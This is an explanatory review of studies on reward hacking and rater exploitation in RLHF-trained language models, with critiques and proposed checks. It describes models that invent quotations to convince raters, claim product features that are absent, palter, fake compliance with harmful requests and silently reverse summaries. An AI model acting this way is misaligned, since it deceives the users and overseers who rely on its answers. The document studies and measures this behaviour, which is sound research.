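To check whether a few gullible raters had produced the averages, Wen and colleagues compared each rater's error rate on the two models' outputs. It was higher on the trained model's outputs for 76% of raters in the general run, 71% in the task-specific run and 90% in programming. They also ran a paired t-test, which uses each rater's change to calculate how likely an average change at least this large would be if the true average change were zero. The probabilities were 0.003 for both question-answering runs and 0.049 for programming. The programming result is only just below the conventional threshold of 0.05 and is based on ten people.

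There is also little evidence that raters tried less hard with the trained model's outputs. In programming, they spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. In question answering, they used the full three minutes for both models. That rules out raters rushing through the trained model's answers, but because time was capped, it can't show whether they needed longer to evaluate a convincing argument.

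Wen and colleagues also used the control model, which they rewarded only for true correctness, to check their training code. Raters judged its outputs on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness improved while approval rose only slightly or fell, the reverse of the pattern under the approval-based rewards. In programming, raters also became more confident and better calibrated, although the payment scheme makes their confidence a poor measure. The researchers conclude that flaws in the rewards caused the misleading behaviour, and that their training code works, since it made the model more accurate when the reward was accurate.

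The second conclusion is limited because the control shows that the code can optimise a reward, but can't show that the two question-answering reward models had a fair chance of recognising a correct answer. In their critique, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that the models had this chance, because the training code cut the passages short and did not show them to the reward models at all.

### Limits that Wen and colleagues acknowledge

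The study covers two kinds of task, answering questions about long passages and writing algorithmic programs. Wen and colleagues expect similar effects in open-ended question answering and practical software work, because the people and reward models there have the same weaknesses, but they did not test either. The study is limited to its two tasks because their answers can be checked. A list of tests can rarely capture an engineer's judgment of a large code change, so the design is easiest to apply where the gap between apparent and actual correctness is easiest to measure.

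Raters had broadly similar skills within each task, and each task had a single time limit, so the results don't show how the effect would change with experts, novices or a longer deadline. Raters also gave a single verdict on the whole output. The researchers suggest that more detailed feedback might be harder to exploit. For example, a rater who had to mark each claim in an argument as supported or unsupported would at least have to judge an invented quotation separately.

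The sampling of questions is a less visible limit. For each comparison, Wen and colleagues drew 100 questions that both models answered correctly, 100 that both answered incorrectly, and 50 that only one answered correctly. They then reweighted the verdicts to estimate approval, correctness and error rates for the whole range of questions. If only one model was right on half of all questions (an illustrative figure), those 50 would represent as many questions as the other 200, so each verdict on them would count four times as much. A few unusual verdicts in that group could noticeably change the overall rates.

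The false positive rate avoids this problem because it uses only the questions that both models got wrong, about 100 in each comparison, without reweighting. It is therefore the most robust of the reported measures, but also the narrowest.

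## The objection that faulty training produced the effect

A comparison before and after training supports a claim about ordinary RLHF only if the training was ordinary. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that the training in the study by Wen and colleagues was not. They posted their critique on LessWrong, an online forum, on 1 December 2025, and it later appeared in ICLR Blogposts 2026. They had planned to extend the study by replacing human feedback with AI feedback, so they began by rerunning its code on the question-answering task with the general reward model. In their first result, as in the paper, the proxy reward rose during training while accuracy slipped.

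Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then noticed that the trained model gave the same letter in about 98% of its answers, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already chose B 88.5% of the time. A rater who judges one answer at a time is unlikely to notice this pattern, and Wen and colleagues did not know about it. It led Chandna, Fluri and Carroll to examine the code that prepares the model's inputs.

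### What the training left out

The code kept only the first 482 tokens of each story. QuALITY passages average more than 5,000 tokens, so the language model typically received less than a tenth of the text. Some cutting was unavoidable because Llama 2 accepts at most 4,096 tokens, but that limit is more than eight times what the code kept. The critics gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the full and shortened versions of each story and asked whether the shortened one was enough to answer the question. GPT-4o judged it insufficient for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. Given the full story, it picked the right option 95% and 92% of the time, respectively, so it was a capable but imperfect judge.

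During reinforcement learning, the reward models received the question, the two options, and the language model's answer and argument, but not the story. Without it, they could not distinguish real quotations from invented ones. Adding the story to the input might be enough to fix the general reward model, because it had learned from ordinary chat comparisons. The task-specific reward model had been trained without the story, so it would need retraining.

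Chandna, Fluri and Carroll say that the paper by Wen and colleagues mentions neither the shortened stories nor the missing ones. This is slightly too strong, because a table in the paper's appendix lists the task-specific reward model's inputs without a passage. But the table also leaves the passage out of the language model's inputs, although the code supplied part of it, so a reader could easily have taken the entries as shorthand.

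The programming prompts were also cut off at 384 tokens. The share of shortened prompts is about 35% in the critique's summary but roughly 30% in its detailed check, with no explanation for the difference. Programs were limited to 384 tokens as well, and some of the benchmark's own sample solutions are longer than that. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll suggest that this limit may have pushed the model towards dense code, which is harder to read, and that missing instructions may have led it to add branches for cases it could not rule out. Wen and colleagues found similar changes in the trained model's programs.

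### Why missing text favours persuasion

A simple model shows how the omissions could produce the published result. Suppose that the reward depends on accuracy with weight w_c and on persuasiveness with weight w_p. The reward that training can gain is then

gain = w_c × (rise in accuracy) + w_p × (rise in persuasiveness)

A reward model without the story can hardly distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so w_c is close to zero. A language model without the story cannot become much more accurate, so the rise in accuracy is also close to zero. Because w_c is multiplied by the rise in accuracy, withholding the story from either model removes most of the incentive to be right and leaves little to improve except persuasiveness.

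The limit on accuracy can be estimated. Let a be the share of questions that the shortened text settles, and suppose the model gets all of those right and guesses on the others. With two options,

highest expected accuracy = a + (1 − a) / 2

The limit on accuracy is 55.7% for the training questions, where a is 11.4%, and 56.8% for the validation questions, where a is 13.6%. Accuracy could exceed these limits, because GPT-4o had to say whether the text settled the answer unambiguously, and weaker clues could lift a guess above 50%. Still, the starting model was right about 52% of the time, so training could add only about five points. The setup therefore nearly guaranteed the finding that correctness failed to rise.

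The same reasoning explains why the model always chose B, since doing so loses almost no reward if accuracy is barely rewarded. It also fits the invented quotations, because a model that has to argue from a passage it mostly lacks has little choice but to make them up.

The critique does not undermine the raters' verdicts. The raters could read the whole passage, and the false positive rates cover only questions that both models got wrong. Because each question had two options, both models must have argued for the same wrong one, so the increase of about 24 points in each question-answering run shows that the trained model's arguments were more convincing. The critique does cast doubt on the cause, specifically on whether training for human approval has this effect when the right answer is attainable.

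### The rerun with full stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then repaired the question-answering experiment with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the language model and the reward model, which meant replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts 128,000 tokens. They also had the language model reason before answering, whereas the original prompt had asked for the answer before the explanation. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the proxy reward rose. In the original study it had fallen from about 52% to 50%.

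The new model had the full story from the beginning but at first scored no better than chance, which the critics attribute to limited fine-tuning. Training then made it accurate, which suggests that a reward model with the story can reward accuracy even without the answer key. The published training curves instead start at 36% and end at 70%. A score so far below chance on two-option questions probably means that many early responses ended without a usable answer, and the critics report that some responses hit the length limit before reaching one.

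Their prompts also add a description of a checker that marks a quotation as verified only if it matches the story word for word, and they tell the reward model not to trust unverified quotations. Such a checker directly counters the invented evidence that misled raters in the original study, so it may have contributed to the improvement along with the longer text.

### What the ablation leaves unseparated

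The rerun changed several things at once, so the critics ran an ablation, an experiment that undoes one change to see what it contributed. They shortened the language model's stories again and withheld them from the reward model, but kept Llama 3.1 and the new prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, compared with 72% in the repaired run. This is good evidence that access to the story produced most of the gain.

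The ablation is much less clear about reward hacking, the exploitation of a flawed reward. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll define it here as a rising proxy reward with falling accuracy, and by that definition it was absent even with the text missing. This conflicts with their summary, in which they attribute the reward hacking in the simulations entirely to the missing text. If that were the whole cause, removing the text again should have brought the hacking back. The fall in accuracy in the original code must also have depended on something else, such as Llama 2, the answer-first prompt or the lack of a quotation checker. The critics did not test these separately. They argue that the result is fragile either way, since it vanished after a change of model or a modest change of prompt.

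Their definition is also narrower than the one that matters for raters. Wen and colleagues looked for approval rising more than correctness, which can happen without correctness falling. If a model's proxy reward climbs while its accuracy stays near 50%, the added reward comes from something other than correct answers. The ablation may therefore have produced the same pattern that Wen and colleagues studied, but only human raters could show whether the arguments had become more misleading.

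The repaired run does not show that exploitation went away. At 72% accuracy, the model still gets more than a quarter of the questions wrong, and its wrong answers could have become more convincing. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll did not recruit raters, reasoning that a model has to exploit the reward model before it can exploit people. But exploitation can occur alongside real improvement.

The critique has other limits, most of which its authors state. They reran only one of the three training set-ups. Each run occupied eight A100 graphics processors for about three days, and they could do only one run at a time. They tuned the learning rate and several other settings by hand for the new model, which was probably necessary, but they did not give the original version of the experiment the same attention. They do not dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead,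 and they accept that this has happened in products trained on user feedback, as distinct from the paid annotators' feedback at issue here. They claim that the effects Wen and colleagues reported are probably much too large.

### The reply from the original researchers

The LessWrong version of the critique includes a reply by the original researchers. They describe their study as a model organism, a system built with a known flaw so that researchers can study its effects. They say the flaws in the reward models were part of the design but the deception of human evaluators was not, because they never prompted the model to deceive, fine-tuned it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. They add that if every hackable reward made the resulting behaviour intentional, the same would be true for models trained on human preferences or standard automatic scores. They see intention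 as a spectrum and accept that people may disagree about where to draw the line.

They defend the shortened text as realistic because popular training libraries, including the one they used, commonly truncate inputs. Leading AI companies may be able to afford training on long texts, but many others may not. They left out the story to imitate weak supervision, since people with little time cannot check every answer against a long document. Earlier experiments on QuALITY had also used judges who could not read the whole passage.

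The argument from weak supervision has some force, because people do rate outputs without the information needed to judge them, as the raters of the robot hand did. But the design imitates this situation badly. In the study's own evaluation, the raters had the passage and three minutes to search it, while the reward model did not have the passage. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll point out that it also lacked the opposing arguments and the quotation-checking tool that judges had in the earlier experiments. A closer imitation would have given the reward model the passage and trained it on the judgments of hurried readers.

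The defence of truncation is weaker. Libraries do shorten long inputs, but this does not show that developers would knowingly train a model to answer questions about text it has not received. The reply is also in tension with the paper, which presents its method as a standard pipeline and contrasts it with earlier work that used rewards designed to be hacked. Studying a deliberately flawed reward is legitimate, but apart from the simplified tests in the programming task, readers of the paper would not have known that the reward was deliberately flawed.

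Wen and colleagues classified earlier studies by whether the reward, data and prompt were innocuous. The dispute suggests also considering what information the model has, because a study can meet all three conditions and still leave the model no way to succeed honestly.

### Why the control could still improve

Wen and colleagues trained a control model on true correctness, and its accuracy rose. That increase seems impossible if the language model lacked the text it needed.

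The programming result is easy to explain. About 65% to 70% of the prompts were complete, so a model rewarded for passing every test had plenty of problems to learn from. The question-answering control is harder to explain. Wen and colleagues state only that its correctness increased, without giving a figure in their text, and several explanations are compatible with that.

- The increase may have been small. A rise from 52% to 56% would fit under the limit that the shortened stories impose.
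- The model may have learned clues that do not depend on the story. True correctness as a reward over thousands of questions could teach it, for example, how right options tend to differ in wording from popular wrong ones.
- The increase may have been partly luck. Raters judged the control on 160 questions, and if the researchers measured correctness on the same sample, a score near 50% has a standard error of about four points.
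- The control may have used different input settings, although nothing in the paper suggests this.

The published evidence does not show which explanation is correct. In the simple model above, the control sets w_c to one and w_p to zero, so training will produce any available gain in accuracy, however small. An increase in accuracy therefore does not show that a large gain was available, unless the researchers compare it with what a well-informed model could achieve.

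### Three checks on the training

Before anyone pays for human raters, a study of this kind needs evidence on three matters, and all of it is cheap by comparison.

To check whether the language model can answer correctly, researchers should have a stronger model or a careful person answer from exactly the inputs the model receives, after any shortening. That score gives a practical upper limit on the model's accuracy. For programming tasks, they should also count how many reference solutions fit within the output limit. Counting how often the model chooses each option takes almost no effort, and here it would have exposed the problem before any rater saw an answer.

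Researchers can test whether a reward model favours correct answers by writing one argument for the right option and one for the wrong option on each question, matched for length and style, and recording how often the model scores the right one higher. A result near 50% means that the reward carries no information about correctness. The reward can be imperfect, since these experiments study imperfect supervision, but it should be about as good as the raters it stands for. For programming, Wen and colleagues checked how well the reward agreed with evaluators. A comparison with gold labels is also needed, because a reward model could agree with raters about style without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

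The control run, trained with a true reward, has to use the same inputs, starting model and settings as the main run. Its accuracy should then approach the ceiling from the first check. If the ceiling is 90% and the control stops at 55%, something in the training is probably broken. If the ceiling is only 56%, the control can reach it, but the experiment still provides little evidence about models that can answer the questions.

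A study that fails a check can still be useful, because someone may want to know what happens when neither the model nor its supervisor has the facts. That situation surely arises in practice, and the researchers should report the result as applying to it.

### A rerun that could decide the matter

The missing experiment would vary the two omissions separately, keep everything else the same and put the results before human raters. It would use one language model with room for the full stories, one prompt and one reward-model design. The four combinations lead to different expectations if missing text caused the effect:

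| Story given to the language model | Story given to the reward model | Expected result if missing text is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| First 482 tokens | None | Accuracy stays near 50% and the false positive rate rises, as in the original study |
| First 482 tokens | Full | Accuracy stays near 50%, with a smaller rise in the false positive rate because invented quotations lose reward |
| Full | None | Accuracy improves little and the false positive rate rises, because the reward does not favour right answers |
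| Full | Full | Accuracy improves and the false positive rate rises no more than in the control |

The last row tests the objection. If its false positive rate rose well beyond the control's, training for approval would have made wrong answers more convincing even though both the model and the reward had access to the facts, and Wen and colleagues would be right about the cause. The third row tests their reply. It combines a model that could answer honestly with a supervisor who cannot check its answers, which is the weak supervision they say they wanted to study. It also avoids the shortened inputs that make the original result hard to interpret.

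Raters would work under the original conditions, including the three-minute limit. Researchers would need to select questions that both the starting model and the trained model got wrong, because a random sample would contain few. If the models' errors were independent and their accuracies were 49% and 72%, about 14% of questions would qualify, or about 36 in a sample of 250.

Three runs of each combination, plus three of a true-correctness control at each story length, make 18 runs. At three days each, they would take 54 days on one machine like the critics', or somewhat less because shortened stories train faster. Judging 250 answers from every trained model, and from the starting model at both story lengths, would take 5,000 judgments, or at most 250 hours, compared with 150 in the original study. Paying raters $3 for each correct judgment would cost at most $15,000.

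Two more runs, one with the answer before the reasoning and one with the answer after it, would help explain why accuracy stopped falling in the ablation. When the answer comes first, the model commits to an option before it has written any argument, so it can only use the argument to defend that choice. The programming task needs a simpler fix, with length limits that fit every problem and reference solution. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll say they would be somewhat surprised if the shortened text explained most of the programming effect, but they did not rerun that experiment.

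## Blinded comparisons and feedback given after the outcome is known

Raters who know that an answer comes from the newer model may expect it to be better and approve it for that reason, so approval could rise even if training had changed nothing. Blinding rules this out by hiding which model version wrote each output.

### What blinding has to control

Besides removing the labels, experimenters have to mix the two versions' outputs in random order, because raters get faster, more tired or better at spotting a familiar kind of error during a session. If raters judged all of the starting model's answers in the morning and all of the trained model's in the afternoon, experimenters couldn't separate the effect of training from that of the time of day.

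As in the study by Wen and colleagues, no rater should judge both versions' answers to the same question. Researchers can still have every rater judge both versions by splitting the questions. With 40 questions, half the raters would see the starting model's answers to questions 1–20 and the trained model's answers to questions 21–40, and the other half would see the reverse. Each rater then serves as their own baseline, and any difference in difficulty between the two sets cancels out.

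Both versions need the same prompts, source texts and limit on output length. Their answers can still differ in length, and evaluators may prefer an answer just because it is longer. Length explained part of the preference for the summarisers of Stiennon and colleagues. Researchers can match answers by length or adjust for it in the analysis. But if the model learned to win approval by writing more, matching removes part of the exploitation the study is meant to measure. It is better to report both the whole effect of training and the part that remains after accounting for length.

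Style is harder to control. A trained model may open every answer with the same polite phrase, and after a dozen answers a rater can tell the versions apart without a label. Another model could rewrite all the outputs in one neutral style, but the rewriting might correct an error, introduce a new one or remove the confident tone that misled people. Noticeable side effects cause a similar problem in drug trials, and some medical researchers ask patients at the end of a trial to guess which treatment they received. Researchers can also ask raters to guess which version wrote each output. If the raters are right much more than half of the time, the blinding has failed.

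### Verdicts on single outputs and choices between two

A blinded rater can judge each output separately or choose between outputs shown side by side. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), a comparison of AI and human replies to people seeking advice online, used both formats. Expert raters scored each reply on six statements, then ranked the four replies to each post with the sources hidden and the order randomised. From the rankings, the researchers calculated how often a reply from one source ranked above a reply from another.

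Ranking forces raters to distinguish between outputs that they might otherwise score equally, but a preference does not show that the rater believed either output. If raters choose the trained model's answer in 60% of pairs, the model may be correct more often, or its wrong answers may be more persuasive. When both answers are wrong, raters must still choose one, though they might have rejected both if asked about each separately. Measuring exploitation therefore requires raters to judge each answer separately, with their judgments checked against gold labels.

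Side-by-side choices are still useful for detecting leniency. A rater who has to choose between a right and a wrong answer gains nothing by lowering the threshold for approval. In the signal detection model, if the two bell curves have equal widths, the chance of choosing the right answer is

P = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ converts a position on the standard bell curve into the share of the curve below it. In the earlier example of leniency, where sensitivity stayed at 0.78, raters would choose the right answer in about 71% of pairs both before and after training. If the share fell instead, they would have become worse at telling right from wrong. Both answers in a pair have to come from the same version of the model, because otherwise the choice also reflects differences in style between the versions.

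### Rating advice before and after the outcome

When a rater reads advice, there is often no known correct answer to compare it with, because the quality of advice depends on what happens to the person who follows it. The experts in *When AI Gives Advice* also ranked replies by long-term impact, imagining that the person followed the advice for several months. Such a ranking is still a prediction, and persuasive advice can influence it.

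In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose asking for the rating after the outcome is known. They argue that a rating given straight after a conversation reflects the benefit the user expects, so the model can earn a higher rating by making the user too optimistic. Once the user has seen the outcome, the model's words can no longer change what the user is rating.

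For their human study, Liang and colleagues trained two versions of Meta's language model Llama-3-8B to act as a shop's chatbot. Both learned through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no reward model. One, which they call the RLHF model, learned from preferences given straight after the conversation. The other, the RLHS model, learned from preferences given after the customer had learned something about how the purchase turned out. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers in both training runs, and people took part only in the test.

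The researchers recruited 200 participants in the United States through Prolific, an online study website, and randomly assigned 100 to each model. Each participant shopped in one of ten scenarios, with ten people per scenario for each model. Nobody could take part twice, because a bad experience with one chatbot might have affected their view of the next.

Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and saw a list of products whose features were hidden. They could ask a chatbot about the feature or the price, and its replies had been generated in advance. They then bought a product or left, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, while non-buyers learned nothing new. Everyone rated their satisfaction again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The regret rate is the share of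 buyers who returned their product.

Liang and colleagues also calculated each participant's true utility. It is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that fails the requirement. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. If the requirement is 8K resolution and two televisions meet it, at $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the other scores 0.77.

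| | RLHF model | RLHS model |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A study that stopped at the first rating would have found the two models about equally good. The drop from the first rating to the second measures how much the conversation had inflated participants' expectations. The RLHF model's rating fell by 1.09 points, while the RLHS model's rating barely changed.

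The researchers used t-tests with a significance threshold of 0.001. The RLHF model's ratings fell significantly (p = 4 × 10⁻⁹), while the RLHS model's ratings did not change significantly (p = 0.90). The models differed significantly in second rating and true utility (both p = 4 × 10⁻⁸) and in regret (p = 5 × 10⁻⁵). First ratings were correlated with true utility for the RLHS model (p = 5 × 10⁻⁴), but not detectably for the RLHF model (p = 0.47).

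These p-values overstate the certainty because the tests treat participants as independent, even though those in the same scenario chose among the same prepared replies. Ten scenarios provide much less evidence about how each model would behave with other products than 100 separate conversations would. Liang and colleagues report, however, that the RLHS model consistently did better across the scenarios.

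A more serious gap is that the human study did not include the starting model. It shows that the RLHF model misled people more than the RLHS model did, but not that training on immediate feedback made the model more misleading. The before-and-after evidence comes from simulated customers, whose satisfaction rose during training while their true utility fell. The study could have tested the starting model with another 100 participants, at its rate of $1.10 each.

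### What the second rating can miss

The fall in ratings also misses some harms. If a chatbot wrongly talks a customer out of a good purchase, the rating does not fall, because the customer never learns what they missed. Buyers also don't learn about the products they did not choose. In one conversation with a simulated customer, a model trained on hindsight feedback said that a $950 dishwasher was the only one known to have adjustable racks, although a $770 model had them too. The customer bought the expensive one. It met the requirement, so learning that would have given no reason to lower the rating, but its true utility was only 0.81. Liang and colleagues present this as a failure of partial hindsight, in which the rater sees only some of the relevant facts.

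Outside a simulated shop, good advice can also turn out badly by chance, and people may blame the adviser. A comparison group that uses another version of the model and is equally exposed to chance helps to correct for this, because bad luck lowers both groups' ratings. Without that group, a fall in one model's ratings would be hard to interpret.

### Where delayed judgment can be used

Delayed judgment requires that a person act on the output and see, during the study, an outcome that can be traced to the advice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) lists common situations that don't meet these conditions. Financial, dietary or career advice may take a long time to show results. The outcomes of job applications and business decisions depend on many things besides the assistant, and historical, interpersonal or political questions may never have a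 decisive answer.

How long researchers need to wait depends on how quickly the consequences stop mattering. In the theoretical analysis by Liang and colleagues, each step into the future counts γ times as much as the one before, with γ below 1. After N steps of hindsight, consequences not yet seen can account for up to γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference between two models. If γ is 0.9, that is 31% after ten steps and 4% after thirty. A short study is therefore enough to judge advice about a purchase, but judging advice about a career plan takes a longer one.

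Researchers can simulate outcomes that would take too long to observe or cause harm, as Liang and colleagues did to train their model. An imperfect simulator can be good enough for training. When they replaced Llama-3.1-70B with the much smaller chatbot model as the simulator, the simulated customers' true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12 in one comparison, against −0.71 with immediate feedback. But when researchers measure exploitation, they use the simulated outcome as the gold label, so any error in the simulator becomes an error in the measurement. The human study avoided this problem because the product table determined the outcome.

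Participants who see many outcomes also learn from them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* reports initial evidence that people who are told the correct answers adjust their reliance on a model within a few interactions. In later trials, their first ratings would then reflect earlier disappointments as well as the current advice. Using each participant once, as Liang and colleagues did, prevents this but requires more people.

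### Comparing model versions with automated graders

Human studies are usually small, so researchers also compare versions of a model by having another model grade thousands of outputs. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang and colleagues tested chatbots from the RLHS project before and after training on immediate feedback. They wrote 3,600 shopping scenarios in which the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, lacked it, or came with no information about that feature. A language model recorded what the chatbot claimed. When the product lacked the feature, Llama-3-8B claimed it was present in 11.8% of replies before training and 67.9% after. When there was no information about the feature, it made that claim in 20.9% of replies before training and 84.5% after.

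More than 80% of the trained model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, which the paper describes as a 48% increase over the baseline. Empty rhetoric (fluent text without substance) rose by 39.8%, and paltering (using true statements to mislead) rose by 57.8%. On two sets of questions outside the shop, the increases were only about 4% to 10%. OpenAI's o3-mini labelled the rhetoric. The paper attributes the satisfaction ratings to an "evaluator" that it does not identify alongside the results, but Llama-3.1-70B was the evaluator in the experiments that produced these chatbots.

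Liang and colleagues recruited 1,200 participants to check the rhetoric labels, with ten judging each of 30 scenarios for each of four kinds of misleading language. Participants agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict, with Krippendorff's alpha (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) ranging from 0.03 to 0.18. The grader matched the majority's verdict 70% to 90% of the time, which gives the labels some support. But the participants had just read a definition of the language they were looking for, so their answers do not show whether it would have misled them in a shop.

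*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) compared public checkpoints (saved copies) of five models after supervised fine-tuning, the imitation stage, and after DPO. Given harmful requests, the models could refuse, comply or fake compliance with an answer that looked harmful but was deliberately useless. The average faking rate was 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 2.6% after DPO, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.44). Scores were based on the models' own multiple-choice selections, with GPT-5-mini checking for refusals, and no human raters took part.

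Five pairs of models are too few to rule out an effect, especially when faking rates changed in different directions. Faking rose from 0.6% to 8.0% in one model and fell from 7.2% to zero in another. The study also tests something different from rater exploitation, since the models chose dishonesty from a list of options and training had not necessarily rewarded them for fooling anyone.

By contrast, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, found a large change between the same two stages. They wrote 940 pairs of documents that differed only in whether the central claim agreed with what models generally accept as true, and had models summarise each document in one sentence. The FaithGap is the share of summaries that were faithful when the claim agreed minus the share when it disagreed. For Tülu 3 70B, an openly released model, the gap grew from 4.2 percentage points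 after supervised fine-tuning to 31.2 after DPO. On safety-related topics, the share of summaries that silently reversed the document's claim rose from 6.2% to 46.9%.

In the researchers' own training run, supervised fine-tuning produced a gap of 9.7 points and DPO added another 12.1. When they changed the preference data to favor faithful summaries of disagreeable claims, the gap after DPO fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. This is good evidence that the preferences caused part of the effect.

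The grader, Qwen-2.5 32B, agreed closely with human annotators on whether a summary was faithful (Cohen's kappa of 0.952). The researchers did not tell it which version of a document it was grading, although the version could often be guessed from the claim. They describe a silent reversal as leaving readers with the opposite belief, but they did not test this on readers. Many of the disagreeable claims were also false, so someone who believed a reversed summary might misunderstand the document but hold a true belief about its subject.

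In an exploitation study, automated graders can compare a chatbot's claim with a product table, or a summary with its source, to produce gold labels for thousands of outputs. Their ratings cannot stand in for human approval, because a person might notice that a claim is false when a grader gave it top marks, or accept a claim that a grader would reject.

A simulated rater can adequately replace people only if its verdicts match theirs on the outputs being tested. Liang and colleagues checked their simulated customer, Llama-3.1-70B, by having 30 people judge each of ten scenarios. The majority preferred the same shop as the simulator in all ten. If the true rate of agreement were only 74%, ten matches out of ten would occur about 5% of the time. The scenarios also came from the training set, so the check does not show whether people and the simulator would still agree about replies from a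 chatbot that had learned to please the simulator.

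## Planting known errors to see what raters catch

Comparing model versions requires a gold label for every output, and for many tasks these labels are hard to get. Summaries have no answer key, for example, and everyday code seldom comes with a full set of tests. Researchers can instead insert a mistake into an output and count how many raters find it.

Medical researchers have used this method on experts. In one study, they added nine major and five minor errors to each of three papers and sent the papers to more than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on peer review, the reviewers found on average only 2.6 to about 3 of the nine major errors. *Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing* reports that in several studies of this kind, no reviewer found every error and some reviewers found none.

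The main argument for planting errors is that the experimenter controls what is wrong with the output, so nobody has to work it out afterwards. The experimenter can also vary how hard the errors are to spot, to see where raters stop noticing them, and can count the misses directly. Counting missed natural errors requires gold labels, because an error that every rater misses is otherwise never recorded.

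### Deliberately misleading summaries

An early application to language models was OpenAI's *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained models to write critiques, short comments that each point out a flaw, and tested whether these helped human evaluators. The task was to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting.

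For each question, a labeller wrote an honest summary and a misleading one, and a model wrote a third. The misleading summary was supposed to be clearly wrong but slow to expose. It might contradict a hard-to-find detail in the text, or leave out something important that a reader could easily overlook. The labeller also recorded the intended flaw, usually one per summary.

Six other labellers then looked for flaws, with each of the three summaries going to one labeller with help and one without. The help was up to eight model-written critiques, which the labeller could use, edit or ignore. Labellers had no time limit and were told to take long enough to find every flaw at least 90% of the time, but to read only as much of the text as they needed.

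Paid labellers, who could take as long as they liked, found the planted flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with help (each figure has a standard error of about five points).

The planted flaws also made it possible to check whether labellers with help reported more flaws because they read better or because they accepted whatever the model suggested. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged whether each reported flaw was valid, and the valid share was 73% without help and 71% with it. Valid reports rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary with help. The same figures imply that invalid reports rose too, from about 0.23 to 0.39.

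### Bugs inserted into code

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues applied the method to programming in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to review code written by ChatGPT. For most of the training data and one of the two test sets, contractors edited ChatGPT's code to insert subtle bugs and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review.

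To keep the bugs from being too easy to find, the researchers required contractors to confirm that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. They did not strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler. They also trained classifiers to tell edited code from unedited code. Small classifiers struggled, which suggests that the editing left no easily detected trace.

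Other contractors, who reported a median of five years' experience with Python, reviewed the code. They could run it and look things up, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. In the assisted condition, the review form already contained the critic's comments, which they could keep, change or delete. Further contractors saw the description of the bug and compared four reviews at a time without knowing who had written them. They scored each review from 1 to 7 on whether it pointed out that bug.

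CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors working alone, and so did ChatGPT with only a prompt. Raters preferred the models' reviews to the contractors' more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' lower catch rate first to their shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge, for example of particular Python libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

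The models also raised many more false alarms, meaning complaints about things that weren't wrong, than people did. (Papers on error detection call these false positives, but here a rater's false positive is a wrong answer the rater approved.) Contractors who worked with CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive reviews than contractors alone. They invented bugs and made trivial complaints more often than contractors alone, but less often than models alone.

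A catch rate means little without the false alarm rate. A reviewer who catches 60% of planted errors and complains about 10% of sound outputs has a sensitivity, d′, of about 1.5. If the same reviewer complains about half of the sound outputs, d′ is only 0.25, and most of the catches could be luck.

### Natural bugs and the ones nobody found

McAleese and colleagues also tested natural bugs from OpenAI's ordinary labelling work. In these cases, a rater had scored ChatGPT's code poorly and identified a clear problem. Raters preferred CriticGPT's reviews to the contractors' 63% of the time, a much smaller margin than on the inserted bugs. CriticGPT had learned mostly from inserted bugs and tended to overlook kinds of error that were rare among them.

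The natural bugs were also less severe and easier for people to spot, which is expected because a person had already caught every one of them. The set therefore leaves out the errors that matter most for rater exploitation, which are the ones raters missed.

A further experiment looked for errors that raters had missed by running CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique at hand. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time.

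The comparison somewhat overstates CriticGPT's advantage, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, and some reviewers may have accepted criticisms that were wrong. Still, it is evidence that some answers rated "flawless" contain errors that reviewers seldom find on a second look without help.

Both studies are now mainly of historical interest. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes CriticGPT as designed for simpler tasks and unsuitable for deployment. OpenAI's later reviewer can read a whole code base and run the code. Its developers accepted a somewhat lower catch rate to get fewer false alarms, because engineers stop using a tool that wastes their time.

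Trębacz and colleagues tested their code reviewer on bugs that people had confirmed in OpenAI's own code. It caught a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than of those in code by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The gap may have causes other than Codex's bugs being better hidden, and the researchers note that the test set contains only problems that people had found.

### Estimating the errors that raters miss

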